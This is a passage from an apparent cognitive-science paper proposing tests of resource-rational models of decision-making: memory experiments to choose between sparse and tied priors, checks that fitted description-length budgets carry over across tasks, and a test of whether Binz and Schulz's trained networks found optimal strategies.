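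Memory experiments could help to choose between priors. Under a sparse prior, relying on a single cue takes fewer nats than weighting four cues equally, but under a prior that ties the cue parameters together it takes more. A researcher could teach people both rules until they applied them equally well, then test them a month later without practice. If storage limits them, their performance should drop more on the rule that takes more nats. The result would then favour one prior over the other without relying on which rule people choose spontaneously. The test assumes that forgetting increases with description length, which would need checking with other pairs of rules.

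The budget C also needs evidence from outside the task. The simplest check is whether a person's fitted value carries over to other tasks. The choice of network determines which strategies are available and how many nats each one takes. If a different type of network, trained under the same limit, ranked people's budgets in a different order, the budgets would reflect the choice of network. The set of tasks should come from a record of the tasks people actually encounter.

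Trained networks show the best strategy for a given budget only if training found the optimum, or something near it. Binz and Schulz's networks chose by estimated value when their budgets were below about 100 nats. To test whether that was the best strategy, someone could hand-build a network that does Thompson sampling and train it further under a 100-nat budget. If it kept its strategy and earned more points than the networks trained from scratch, value-based choice was not the best use of 100 nats. People who choose by estimated value might then resemble the networks because both failed to find a better strategy, in which case neither would be optimal.
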